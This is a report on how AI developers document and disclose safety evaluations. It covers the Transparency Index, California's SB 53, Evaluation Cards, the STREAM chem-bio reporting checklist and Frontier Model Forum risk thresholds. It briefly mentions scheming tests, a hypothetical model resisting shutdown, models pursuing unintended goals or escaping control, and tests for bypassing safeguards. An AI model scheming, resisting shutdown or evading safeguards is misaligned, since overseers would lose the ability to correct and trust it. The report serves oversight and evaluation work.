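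Google now publishes cards for small models too. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page had entries up to August 2026, among them Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

### Scoring the companies

The Transparency Index is the main outside attempt to measure what companies disclose. Its researchers come from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. They first published it in 2023, and the third edition, from December 2025, covers 13 companies.

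Each of the 100 indicators is worth one point. Thirty-four concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power; 30 the model and its release; and 36 its use afterwards. Seven companies wrote reports on their own practices for the team to score. The team compiled reports on the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, by searching for information with AI agents and checking each item by hand. Companies can also clarify their practices and disclose more during the process. The companies therefore supply much of the evidence, while the researchers write the indicators and award the points. One of the lead researchers, Kevin Klyman, took a job at Google in October 2025. The team had finalised all scores by then, and a colleague reviewed his contributions.

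A general description doesn't necessarily earn a developer the point for an indicator. The first indicator covers how a developer acquires its data. OpenAI's system card for o3 listed public information from the internet, information from partners, and information from users and human trainers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI 0 on this indicator.

The Index's average score in 2025 was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have no incentive to be very open.

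The 17-point fall overstates the decline because the team rewrote the indicators and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, none of which did well. It also required every company to submit a report in 2024, but not in 2025. Still, some of the decline is real. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Meta's score halved even though it wrote its own report in both years.

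Most companies disclose that they evaluate their models for capabilities and risks, but they say much less about how, and often not enough for an outsider to repeat the test. No company adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with its test data, which a reader would need to know to judge contamination.

A high score shows that a company is open, not that it is safe. A developer could earn the point for disclosing its risk thresholds even if nobody else would accept them. But the Index has changed behaviour. In 2024, the companies disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators on average, mostly because they were asked.

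### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, turned part of this practice into law. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2024. Three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, sponsored SB 53. In its analysis, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the bill a "very light-touch approach" that relied on transparency. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

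The act covers "frontier developers", who have trained or begun to train a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. By the time a developer deploys a new frontier model, or a substantially modified one, it must publish a transparency report giving:

- its website and a way for people to contact it;
- the model's release date, languages and types of output;
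- its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

A developer whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far third-party evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its own safety framework. The developer can put these summaries in a model card or system card, so they are the legal minimum for a large developer's system card in 2026.

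The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escaping control. A developer can meet the duty without reporting results by age, sex or race, which was central to the 2018 proposal.

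Developers also keep most of their discretion over testing. The act does not prescribe any test, harness or elicitation method, or require the level of detail found in STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological evaluations. Developers set their own thresholds. They must disclose how far outsiders were involved, but they don't have to involve any. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described amendments that would have required yearly third-party audits from 2030, but the enacted law does not require them. The invented developer's single sentence could plausibly pass as a summary of an assessment and its result.

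Developers may also redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties, which apply only to large developers and are capped at $1 million per violation.

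The law also brings in industry practice by requiring a large developer's safety framework to describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". Companies that help write best-practice notes are therefore helping to define the practices they will later describe to the state.

If the law had applied in 2025, Google would have owed a report on Gemini 2.5 Pro at launch, three weeks before its card appeared, provided the model was above the computing threshold. The law exempts access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model, but Google would have had difficulty claiming that exemption for a heavily promoted product, even one labelled a preview. OpenAI could not have excused GPT-4.1 by calling it "not a frontier model", because the law defines the term by the computing power used in training, including the training of any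 earlier model it builds on. Outsiders would have struggled to check whether GPT-4.1 met that definition, since training compute is among the things that companies disclose least. If GPT-4.1 was a modified version of an earlier model, the duty to report would have depended on whether the change was substantial, and each large developer describes in its own framework how it decides that.

### Evaluation cards

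A law can make a company publish a report, but readers still have to compare it with reports in other formats. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) proposes using software to compare them. Unlike model cards, which describe models, its cards describe test results. The project belongs to the EvalEval Coalition, whose contributors mostly work at universities, with some at Hugging Face and IBM Research. One author lists OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among his funders.

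Developers have rarely filled in new forms researchers designed for them, so Reuel and colleagues collect what is already public. They reviewed 52 papers to decide what a good report contains and interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists. Their software gathers scores from leaderboards, testing tools and contributors, and matches different names for the same model.

It files each score under five levels: the *family*, a group of related benchmarks; the *composite*, several benchmarks combined under one name; the individual *benchmark*; the *split*, a part of that benchmark; and the *metric*, the rule for scoring. In the paper's example, a reported GPT-5 score of 0.994 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, belongs to the MATH family, the composite published by Artificial Analysis, the benchmark MATH-500, its advanced-maths split, and the accuracy metric. The full path shows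 whether another developer's "MATH" score comes from different problems.

Each result also carries four signals. Reproducibility flags missing settings needed to rerun the test. For an ordinary benchmark, the required settings are the maximum answer length and the "temperature", which controls how random the model's word choices are. Agentic tasks also require the harness, the plan and the limits of the run. Completeness is the share of 28 documentation fields that are filled in. Provenance shows whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, along with known risks of the benchmark. Comparability flags results for the same model and test that differ by more than 5 per cent, and shows which settings differed.

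Reuel and colleagues applied this to about 102,000 results from 5,816 models. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. In 180 pairs of model and benchmark for which both the developer and an outsider had reported scores, the outsiders had supplied an average of 16.6 per cent of the basic settings and the developers none. For 98.2 per cent of all pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had measured the same thing, 94 of 181 groups of results differed by more than the threshold.

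Some of these numbers partly reflect the software. The median benchmark had only 10.7 per cent of its documentation fields filled, but many fields depend on descriptions that the team had matched to just 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The 5 per cent threshold also makes no allowance for chance, so two honest runs of a test as short as the invented developer's could easily trigger the flag.

The comparison between developers and outsiders is harder to dismiss because it covers the same models and benchmarks. Developers know their settings and could publish them with almost no effort. Evaluation cards do not force them to, because Reuel and colleagues only display what is missing, without assigning grades or setting a pass mark. For agentic tests, no result included the plan and limits of the run.

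## STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological evaluations

In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory work, the same as the older o1 model. OpenAI had used a multiple-choice format with one right answer per question. In a much harder format that SecureBio later recommended, where the model must pick out every right answer, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that scores in the easier format had reached a ceiling, which hid the difference between the models. The two versions of the test also had slightly different questions, which may explain some of the difference in results.

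An expert who saw only the headline score could not have worked this out, and a longer report doesn't necessarily help. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 ran to 122 pages, 36 of them on severe risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Anthropic's report included a score on 33 private questions about biological weapons but no example question, so a biologist could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan an experiment.

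STREAM, short for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports", is a checklist of the details that would let an outside expert judge AI evaluations. Its first version covers only chemical and biological benchmarks.

### Who wrote it

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published *STREAM (ChemBio)* in August 2025. They came mainly from GovAI (a British research organisation), METR, SecureBio and Stanford. None of these organisations develops frontier models, but METR and SecureBio test such models with the cooperation of their developers.

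One author, Luca Righetti, had written a checklist for judging companies' reports on weapons-related tests. The three lead authors separately extended it to cover shortcomings they had seen in recent reports, then merged their drafts. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. Five people also used a near-final version to score two real reports, and the authors clarified the wording in response.

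Companies had some influence over what the checklist leaves out. STREAM sought comments from leading companies and outside evaluators and adjusted its criteria to avoid giving safety teams much extra work. It also changed or removed criteria that reviewers considered too sensitive. These reviewers included biosecurity experts and people who knew how the major companies run their tests.

The authors drafted and revised the checklist, and their account mentions no vote or veto for reviewers. But they don't explain who decided when people disagreed, how many of the 23 worked for companies, or which criteria they removed. The acknowledgements name 28 people but not their employers. So an outsider can't check whether a company's objection led the authors to leave out something readers needed.

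### What a report must contain

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. A report gets half a point for a criterion if it meets all the minimum requirements, and a full point if it also provides all or most of the additional details. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic marking, so normally no more than 23 apply to one test. The information must be in the report itself, even if the benchmark's designers have published it elsewhere. The table combines some related criteria.

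| Subject | Minimum | Added for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat relevance** | | |
| Threat | Likely attacker, route to harm, ability tested | Why this test suits this threat, and its main limits |
| Meaning of a score | Whether the test could show that the ability is present or absent | The scores that would show it, the reason, and when the developer chose them |
| Example | One question and answer, redacted if necessary | Whether it is typical |
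| **Test construction** | | |
| Size | Number of questions used | Size of the full test and choice of subset |
| Format | Type of answer | Unusual scoring; departures from the designer's method |
| Answer key | Designers' employer, and their qualifications if in-house | Quality checks; treatment of ambiguous questions |
| Human marking | Markers' qualifications and employer, instructions, blinding, agreement | Number of markers, recruitment, handling of disputes, agreement statistic |
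| Automatic marking | Model used, instructions, any check against other markers | Modifications, sample prompt, agreement statistic |
| **Elicitation** | | |
| Version | Whether it matches the released model, and its safeguards | Estimated difference in ability from the released model |
| Safeguards | Those active, and attempts to bypass them | Effort spent on bypassing them; number of refusals |
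| Methods | Prompting, sampling, tools, harness, fine-tuning | Prompt design, settings, limits on time or tokens, fine-tuning data |
| **Performance** | | |
| Score | A suitable statistic, such as the mean | A clearly labelled number |
| Uncertainty | Confidence interval or standard error | Number of runs |
| Other conditions | Major variations tried, with results | Whether this is the most worrying score; any contamination check |
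| **Baseline** | | |
| With people | Number, qualifications, score, time allowed, resources | Recruitment, uncertainty, incentives, time spent |
| Without people | Reason, and another point of comparison | Evidence for the reason; weaknesses of the comparison |
| **Interpretation** | | |
| Conclusion | Level of ability or risk, and its effect on decisions | Weight of each test; other evidence |
| Contrary evidence | Results that would have meant a higher risk | Whether the developer registered these in advance |
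| Forecast | Likely improvement in three to six months | Reason, and when a later model might reach a threshold |
| Time for review | Some statement of how long the team had | A rough figure |
| Disagreement | Whether there was any | What it was about and how the developer handled it |

The first group of criteria connects the score to a possible harm. A model that fails an easy test probably lacks the ability to cause that harm, so a low score can rule out a danger. A high score on the same test may only mean that the developer needs to do more testing. Readers also need to know whether the developer chose the cutoff between low and high scores before seeing the results.

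The criteria on test construction help readers judge how hard the test was and whether the marks are reliable. Models can sometimes guess the answers to multiple-choice questions, and automatic markers have biases. For example, researchers have found that some models recognise answers from their own model family and mark them more generously.

Readers need the elicitation details because refusals, like weak prompting, can make a model look less capable than it is. In SecureBio's 2026 assessment of a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, for example, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90 per cent of the questions on a test about especially dangerous pathogens but did better than GPT-5.5 on those it answered.

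An average score shows how a model usually performs, while the highest shows its most worrying performance. Reporting several setups also makes it harder to publish only the most convenient result. The baseline criteria cover the experts' time, resources and incentives because these affect the human score too.

The last group covers the developer's judgement. To assess the developer's conclusion, readers need to know which results it was based on and what would have changed it. They also need to know how long the safety team had before release, because some companies have allowed only hours or days.

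### A poor entry and a better one

The invented developer reported that its model scored 57 per cent on an internal test of laboratory troubleshooting, compared with an expert baseline of 50 per cent. STREAM comes with a three-page template. Here is a shortened version, filled in for the same test with more invented details.

| Heading | The developer's entry |
|---|---|
| Threat | A novice with a biology degree and a small budget tries to grow a known pathogen. Good advice after a failed experiment could remove an obstacle. The test covers harmless organisms and written advice only. |
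| Meaning of the score | Below the expert average, the test rules out expert-level troubleshooting. At or above it, the company adds protections. The company set this rule before testing. |
| Example | "Yeast stopped growing although sugar remained. What would you check first?" Correct answer: the nitrogen supply. Half the experts got this right, which is typical. |
| Construction | 100 open questions, all used. Four company biologists with doctorates wrote the questions and rubrics, and two outside virologists checked them. |
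| Marking | An unmodified language model marked every answer once against the rubric. Two biologists marked 40 answers blind and agreed with it on 36 (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was about 0.8). |
| Elicitation | The release version, but without refusal training or filters; no refusals. Literature search; best of five answers; at most 20,000 tokens per answer. Engineers tuned the prompt on these same 100 questions. |
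| Results | 57% (95% interval 47 to 67). With a plain prompt and no tools, 41% (31 to 51). One run of each. No contamination check. |
| Baseline | 12 biologists with doctorates, recruited through company contacts: 50% (95% interval 42 to 58). Five minutes per question, no internet, flat fee. |
| Interpretation | The model reached the threshold, so the company added a filter. A score above 75% would have meant a higher risk level, but the company did not register this in advance. Better tools may add 5 to 10 points in six months, and the next model may score above 75%. The team had three days for review, and one of its four members wanted an uplift study first. |

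An outside biologist could now object that the comparison favours the model, which could search the literature while the experts had five minutes and no internet. The biologist could also object that the engineers tuned their prompt on the test questions. The filter may still have been sensible, but the evidence that the model matches experts is weak.

The entry would still score well, because STREAM grades only the reporting. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the grade to judge whether a model is safe. They also don't consider the checklist sufficient for red-teaming or uplift studies, which raise other problems. In an uplift study, for instance, people assigned to work without AI might secretly use a chatbot at home.

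### How three company reports scored

Reed and colleagues applied the checklist to the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025 and among the most detailed of their time. The companies wrote these reports before STREAM existed. The trial was not independent, because the three researchers who did the scoring had all helped write STREAM.

For most tests, two of the three assessors separately judged each criterion and wrote down their reasons. Only one did the first assessment of the Gemini report, because time was short. All three then discussed every judgement and settled a few lasting disagreements by majority vote. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams and invited objections, but made the final decision themselves.

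The best-documented test in the o3 report, on laboratory protocols, at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria. Another test in the same report, with long questions about biological risk, met 8 of 22. No test in the Claude report met more than 11 of 23, and no test in the Gemini report met more than 5 of 19.

The results are better if one counts the best report on each criterion. Eight of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partly met. A company could therefore have improved its report considerably by copying its rivals' practices. For example, Gemini's report gave confidence intervals for the virology test, which the other two did not, but it left out the human scores that both of them included.

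That omission mattered because Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores for the six tests. Gemini beat the experts on three and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison slightly favors Gemini, because the experts took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did.

No report met the remaining seven criteria. The most notable gaps were example questions, full details of elicitation, and the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but didn't clearly explain how the results would together indicate a higher risk level. Developers may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole, and Reed and colleagues ask only that they publish an indicative set of worrying results beforehand, which they could revise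 later.

### Later reports and other risks

Three reports from one spring provide little evidence of current practice, and Reed and colleagues recommended repeating the exercise as new models came out. However, no STREAM scores for 2026 reports appear to have been published, and GovAI's page on the standard listed no later version in January 2026.

Other organisations have written reporting guidance for different purposes. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, from the American think tank IAPS, covers the risks of models that companies use internally, sometimes weeks before announcing them. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, gives general advice, such as stating what a test is for and documenting its data and methods. The November 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's comparison covers eight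 companies but does not score them against STREAM. It notes, for example, that Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for biological but not chemical risks.

An outside evaluator can supply many of the details that companies omitted in 2025. SecureBio reported that GPT-5.5 scored 52.0 per cent, plus or minus 0.3, on the 322-question virology test over at least ten runs. OpenAI had switched off its biological content filter, and the model refused no questions. GPT-5.5 outperformed every expert who had taken the test, though SecureBio notes that experts often answer only some of the questions in its tests.

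### Publishing detail without helping an attacker

The main objection to reporting this much detail is that it could help attackers. A company that explains how it got dangerous advice out of a model may be showing them how to do the same. Even a vague report can draw their attention to a method they had not considered. Publishing test questions also risks contamination, in which the questions end up in a model's training data and make its later scores unreliable.

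The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, had addressed this a few months before STREAM appeared. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from March 2025, reflects the preliminary thinking of its member companies and sorts information by who should see it.

| Tier | Who sees it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | General methods, models tested, main findings, limitations, example tasks |
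| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, researchers and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods and analysis, elicitation techniques |
| 3 | Those responsible for preventing the harm | Specific weaknesses of a model, training data, private test questions |

The two documents largely agree on example questions. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that a public report on a benchmark include one question, with hazardous details such as the name of a virus removed, and STREAM allows the same redactions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all belong to the Forum, yet none of their three reports included an example. Security may justify withholding particular questions, but it is a poor excuse for leaving out every example, because hazardous details can be removed and one question reveals very little of a private test.

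They differ more over elicitation. STREAM's minimum is a public list of the methods used, and full credit requires details such as prompt design and token limits. The Forum puts these techniques in its second tier. It notes that many experts favoured publishing them but there was no consensus, and suggests that developers could instead give the hours spent or general principles, such as the use of tools. The invented developer could then report that its engineers spent 80 hours and gave the model tools, without mentioning the five attempts per question. Readers could not tell how much those attempts had raised the score.

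STREAM lets a developer withhold sensitive details without losing credit if its report confirms that it shared them with an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party publicly vouches for them. Readers must still trust that party. California's law does not require outside confirmation when a company redacts its report.

This matters most for the most dangerous models. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims its model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check the claim. If a model has crossed a threshold, researchers may publish little more than the overall risk level. That is reasonable, because details of a test the model passed would help an attacker more than details of one it failed. But the public will then learn least about the models that most worry their developers, and the developer usually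 decides whether its results are too hazardous to publish.

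## The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomies of evaluations, risks and thresholds

STREAM was written mostly by people outside the big AI companies, who asked company staff for comments. At the Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, staff of the member companies supply most of the material, and outside experts comment when asked. The Forum's documents are not binding, but they explain how the largest developers sort their tests, which dangers they test for and what they count as a dangerous result.

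### Members, money and method

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists all six on its board. The Forum's *Our mission* page defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A new member must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, has a record of safety work, and intends to contribute. Universities and consumer groups therefore cannot join.

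Member fees pay for the Forum, which had revenue of $2 million in its 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. It is a 501(c)(6), the American tax category for business leagues. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, answers to a board of member representatives, four of whom have job titles in policy or global affairs. The Forum says it does not lobby, but it answers officials' requests for comment, including one on NIST's draft guidance about misuse, and it testified at a House hearing in June 2026, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page.

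The Frontier Model Forum has changed its working method little since it published *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* in July 2024. Its staff interview safety experts at the member firms, hold workshops with them and, "where possible", take comments from outside researchers. Outsiders have had a larger role in biology, where the Forum holds regular meetings of company and external biosafety experts. But they have no seat on the board, so they can only advise on a text, not block it.

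Some of the companies' money also reaches outside test builders. The four founding members and several philanthropists set up the $12 million AI Safety Fund, which supported SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all reported scores on that test, which they helped pay for through the fund. The Forum took over the fund after its first manager, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was closing. A grant doesn't give the funder control of the questions, but a body that depends on company fees now manages money meant to enable independent evaluations.

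### Sorting the tests

In its December 2024 taxonomy, the Frontier Model Forum sorts pre-deployment evaluations by method and objective. The methods are benchmarks, red-teaming exercises and controlled trials. The objectives are to find a model's maximal capability, test its safeguards and measure uplift.

Evaluators usually test for maximal capability after the model has been trained to follow instructions but before it has guardrails. They may use any tool, including fine-tuning. But the Forum advises them to imitate a specific attacker, such as someone who has stolen the model's weights but lacks the computing power to retrain it, rather than one with unlimited resources. This is sensible, but it gives the developer considerable discretion, because assuming a weaker attacker justifies a weaker test and so a lower "maximal" score.

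A company runs safeguard tests after it adds guardrails, and again whenever it changes the training data, adds a tool or builds the model into a larger system. Some tests are domain-agnostic, such as looking for a technique that gets past every protection at once. Others are domain-specific, such as checking whether a filter stops the model from explaining how to make a new pathogen.

The scheme treats uplift studies as a separate objective, but an uplift study is a type of controlled trial and could serve either of the other two objectives. The Forum's summary table leaves uplift studies out. A more serious gap is that the list has no separate objective for propensity. If a company found its model resisting shutdown, that worrying result would not clearly fit under any of the objectives.

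A companion taxonomy from the same month covers only biology. The Frontier Model Forum sorted biology tests by method and by biological domain, with help from outside biologists and member firms. The Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (May 2025) then matched methods to abilities.

| What the model might do | Methods the Forum suggests |
|---|---|
| Supply harmful biological knowledge or carry out research by itself | Benchmarks and representative laboratory tasks |
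| Think up or judge ideas for a biological threat | Red-teaming with biosafety experts; perhaps uplift studies |
| Help non-experts troubleshoot a protocol | Uplift studies |
| Help people get materials, release a weapon or escape detection | Uplift studies may give some evidence |

By this table the invented developer, which tested troubleshooting with written questions alone, chose the weaker method for its purpose.

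### Three ways to assess a capability

A company still has to turn test scores into a judgement about danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three approaches, which differ mainly in cost and in how closely they resemble a real attack.

A relative assessment compares the new model with an older one. The company can stop testing if the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model it has already judged safe without safeguards. It can also stop if the new model is about as capable as one it made safe with safeguards, and it will use the same safeguards again. The tests are mostly automatic and take days. The method works well for small models, but any mistake in the earlier judgement carries over to the new one, and benchmark scores become a poor guide as a model nears a threshold. The Forum accepts modest gains without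 deeper testing only when the model seems far from the threshold.

In a bottleneck assessment, experts first identify a step at which would-be attackers usually fail, and the company then tests whether the model could get them past it. The invented laboratory test is an assessment of this kind. These assessments take from a few days to a couple of weeks. Companies often use expert performance as the cut-off. If a novice using the model still does much worse than an expert, they consider the obstacle to remain. The Forum advises either leaving a margin for later improvements in elicitation or treating the result as valid only for a limited time.

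The experts may have picked the wrong step, though. A model that can't devise new biological threats in a test might still help an attacker in some way that nobody tested. An attacker could also combine two models, one good at ideas and the other at practical details, even if neither seemed dangerous when tested alone.

A threat simulation does not require evaluators to guess the bottleneck. It can be an uplift study in which novices attempt a safe imitation of a long stretch of the attack. The Forum considers this the most direct measure widely available. It can still overstate the risk, because the organisers provide a laboratory, materials and a clear goal that a real attacker would have to find, or understate it, because a small study can miss a real effect. Since these studies are expensive, the Forum suggests running them occasionally to measure the risk from AI in general, rather than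 for every release.

Most of this advice is useful, and in much of it the Forum admits weaknesses that a company's publicity would leave out. The advice is weaker where it would restrict what developers can do. The Forum describes registering methods in advance, as the British AI Security Institute does, as something "some developers may also at times choose". It adds that this may be undesirable, because evaluators often discover flaws in an experiment only while running it. That is true, but a developer could register a plan and then publish its reasons for departing from it. The Forum also allows limited deployments to begin while in-house testing continues, if early results suggest little risk.

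### Which risks count

All this testing covers only the risks that companies have decided to include in their safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) gives four features that make a risk suitable:

- **Marginal risk.** The model makes the harm more likely or easier than existing tools, such as search engines, already do.
- **Severity and scale.** It could badly hurt many people or cause economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars.
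- **Credibility.** Someone can describe a believable route from the model to the harm, even an unlikely one.
- **Speed and irreversibility.** The harm could arrive at once or be impossible to undo, so there might be no time to respond.

The Forum finds growing agreement that three domains qualify: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; advanced cyberattacks, for instance on critical infrastructure; and advanced autonomous behaviour. The third domain includes models that pursue unintended goals and models that speed up AI research until nobody can keep up with it. In June 2025 every member's framework covered at least two of these domains.

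These criteria lead companies to leave some harms out of their frontier frameworks. The smile detector's errors on older men don't meet the severity criterion and probably don't meet the one for speed. A million small frauds committed with a chatbot might do enormous damage in total, but the damage would be gradual, and the victims could in principle get their money back. The Forum says many companies deal with such harms under broader risk policies, but those policies don't necessarily include a threshold at which the company promises to hold back a model, as a frontier framework does.

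The severity threshold is also high. The Forum concedes that developers have no standard definition of "catastrophic," and it points to the British government's National Risk Register, which applies the term to events that kill more than 1,000 people or cost tens of billions of pounds. California's law sets a lower threshold, so an AI-assisted cyberattack that destroyed $5 billion of property could be catastrophic under the law but fall short of the economic figure the Forum cites.

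A developer also judges for itself whether a route to harm is credible. The Forum warns developers against becoming "overly speculative", which is fair when evidence is thin, but the company deciding what counts as speculation is also the company that would have to delay its product. The EU Code of Practice has a separate list of systemic risks, which gives companies that sign it a starting point.

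### Where to put the threshold

Once a company has chosen a risk, it can base the threshold on computing power, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. It can also use the probability and size of the harm, which are what people care about but are very hard to estimate reliably. Most companies compromise by basing the threshold on a capability of the model. Meta starts from an outcome, such as a small group making a biological weapon, and asks how much the model would contribute.

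Frameworks usually apply two thresholds in turn. The first is a capability threshold, which the Forum calls an *enabling capability threshold*. A model that reaches it may still be released. The company adds safeguards, then uses an *acceptable deployment threshold* to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough.

Both decisions depend on what the company compares its model with. Suppose a company tolerates an uplift of up to 5 percentage points, and 10 per cent of people succeed at a harmful task without AI. Three models then come out one after another, and the success rates with them are 14, 18 and 22 per cent. If the company compares each model with the best tool already available, every uplift is 4 points and every model passes. If it always compares with the original 10 per cent, the uplifts are 4, 8 and 12 points, and the second and third models fail.

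The Forum calls the cumulative problem "risk creep". It also reports the companies' objection that, under a fixed baseline, a careful developer could hold back a model while a careless rival sells an equally dangerous one, leaving the public no safer. The objection has some merit, but it also gives every company a reason to relax its standards once any of them has done so. In June 2025 Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its first assessment of a model, before considering safeguards. Microsoft compared its models with currently available tools, and Meta looked for "net new" outcomes that existing tools, including other companies' models, did not already allow. The Forum did not settle which baseline companies should use.

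### One danger, three definitions

The companies agree most on the risk of a model helping amateurs make a known biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "non-expert uplift" and found slight variations on it in all six members' frameworks. Companies revise these frameworks, so the table gives the definitions as of May 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
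| **Name** | CBRN-3 | High | Critical capability level |
| **Who gets help** | People with a basic science or engineering background | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | A "low-resourced actor" |
| **With what** | Obtaining, producing or deploying CBRN weapons | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Scientific protocols with both peaceful and harmful uses |
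| **How much** | "Significantly assist" | "Meaningful" assistance | "Significantly assist", giving a "substantial increase" in ability to cause mass casualties |
| **Compared with** | Online resources of 2023 | Tools available in 2021 | Not stated |

All three companies are worried about people who could not do this unaided, and require the help to be more than trivial, but none gives a number. The Forum acknowledges that "significant" has no agreed meaning, which leaves developers to use their own judgement and makes their results hard to compare.

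Suppose someone runs a threat simulation with science graduates, and every company regards an uplift of 20 percentage points as significant. In this invented example, 10 per cent of the graduates succeed with the tools of 2021, 16 per cent with the internet of 2023, 28 per cent with everything available today, and 32 per cent with the new model. Against OpenAI's 2021 baseline the uplift is 22 points, so the model reaches High. Against Anthropic's 2023 baseline it is 16 points, so the model stays below CBRN-3. A company that compared its model with today's tools would find an uplift of 4 points and might see little cause for concern. Google DeepMind's staff would have to choose a baseline before they could calculate the uplift.

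The differences in the other rows also affect which cases each threshold covers. A model that helped someone steal a finished weapon, but not make one, could reach Anthropic's threshold, which covers "obtaining", but not OpenAI's. Help with a radiological device would count under Anthropic's threshold but fall outside OpenAI's category. The terms for actors also differ in scope, since a trained virologist with no money is a low-resourced actor but not a novice.

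Microsoft and OpenAI both have levels called High and Critical but define them differently, so a "High" in both companies' reports doesn't necessarily mean that they found the same thing. A model can reach Microsoft's High level by giving meaningful help with a known weapon to a "medium-skilled" person, such as someone with a science education, whom OpenAI might well call a novice. Microsoft's top level, Critical, includes models that significantly lower the barriers for a *low-skilled* person. OpenAI reserves its Critical level for models that help experts with highly dangerous new threats or can complete the work without people.

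Two companies that agreed a model had crossed a risk threshold might still apply different safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum, OpenAI's framework in June 2025 let the company adjust its safeguards if a rival had released a similarly capable system without comparable protections. OpenAI would have to confirm that this did not meaningfully raise the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic had a similar clause and also promised to argue for regulation. Google said its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other companies adopted them.

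### What outside assessors are for

An outsider could at least check whether a company had applied its own definition properly. The Frontier Model Forum's August 2025 report on third-party assessments lists three possible functions for outsiders.

*Confirmation* means checking the developer's work. Assessors may rerun the developer's tests, review whether those tests measure what they should, or examine the whole argument from the results to the release decision. Rerunning tests can uncover software mistakes or a score that depends on the wording of a prompt. Reviewing the argument can reveal that the developer ignored contrary evidence, but it cannot show how the model behaves.

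*Robustness* means testing the same safety claim by a different method. METR does this with its own tasks for autonomous research, and Apollo Research with its tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. Robustness also includes adversarial testing, where outsiders try to break the safeguards.

*Supplementation* means lending the company expertise or staff, such as a biosecurity specialist who designs a test for internal use. It can greatly improve an evaluation without making it more independent, because the specialist helps the developer's team rather than checking its work.

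The developer decides which of these it wants, if any. The Forum advises companies to bring in outsiders "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals" and to give them only the minimum information they need. It says outside assessment can complement internal processes but does not replace them. It also allows a developer's own employees to carry out open-ended assessments if they are sufficiently independent of the team that did the original tests. This may be good management, but an assessment by employees isn't third-party in any ordinary sense.

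This caution reflects real constraints. Few organisations can do the work, some tests expose hazardous information, and a leak of model weights would be very serious. But a company could follow all of the Forum's advice and still never let an outsider test the model it was most worried about.

### Pooled experience and its limits

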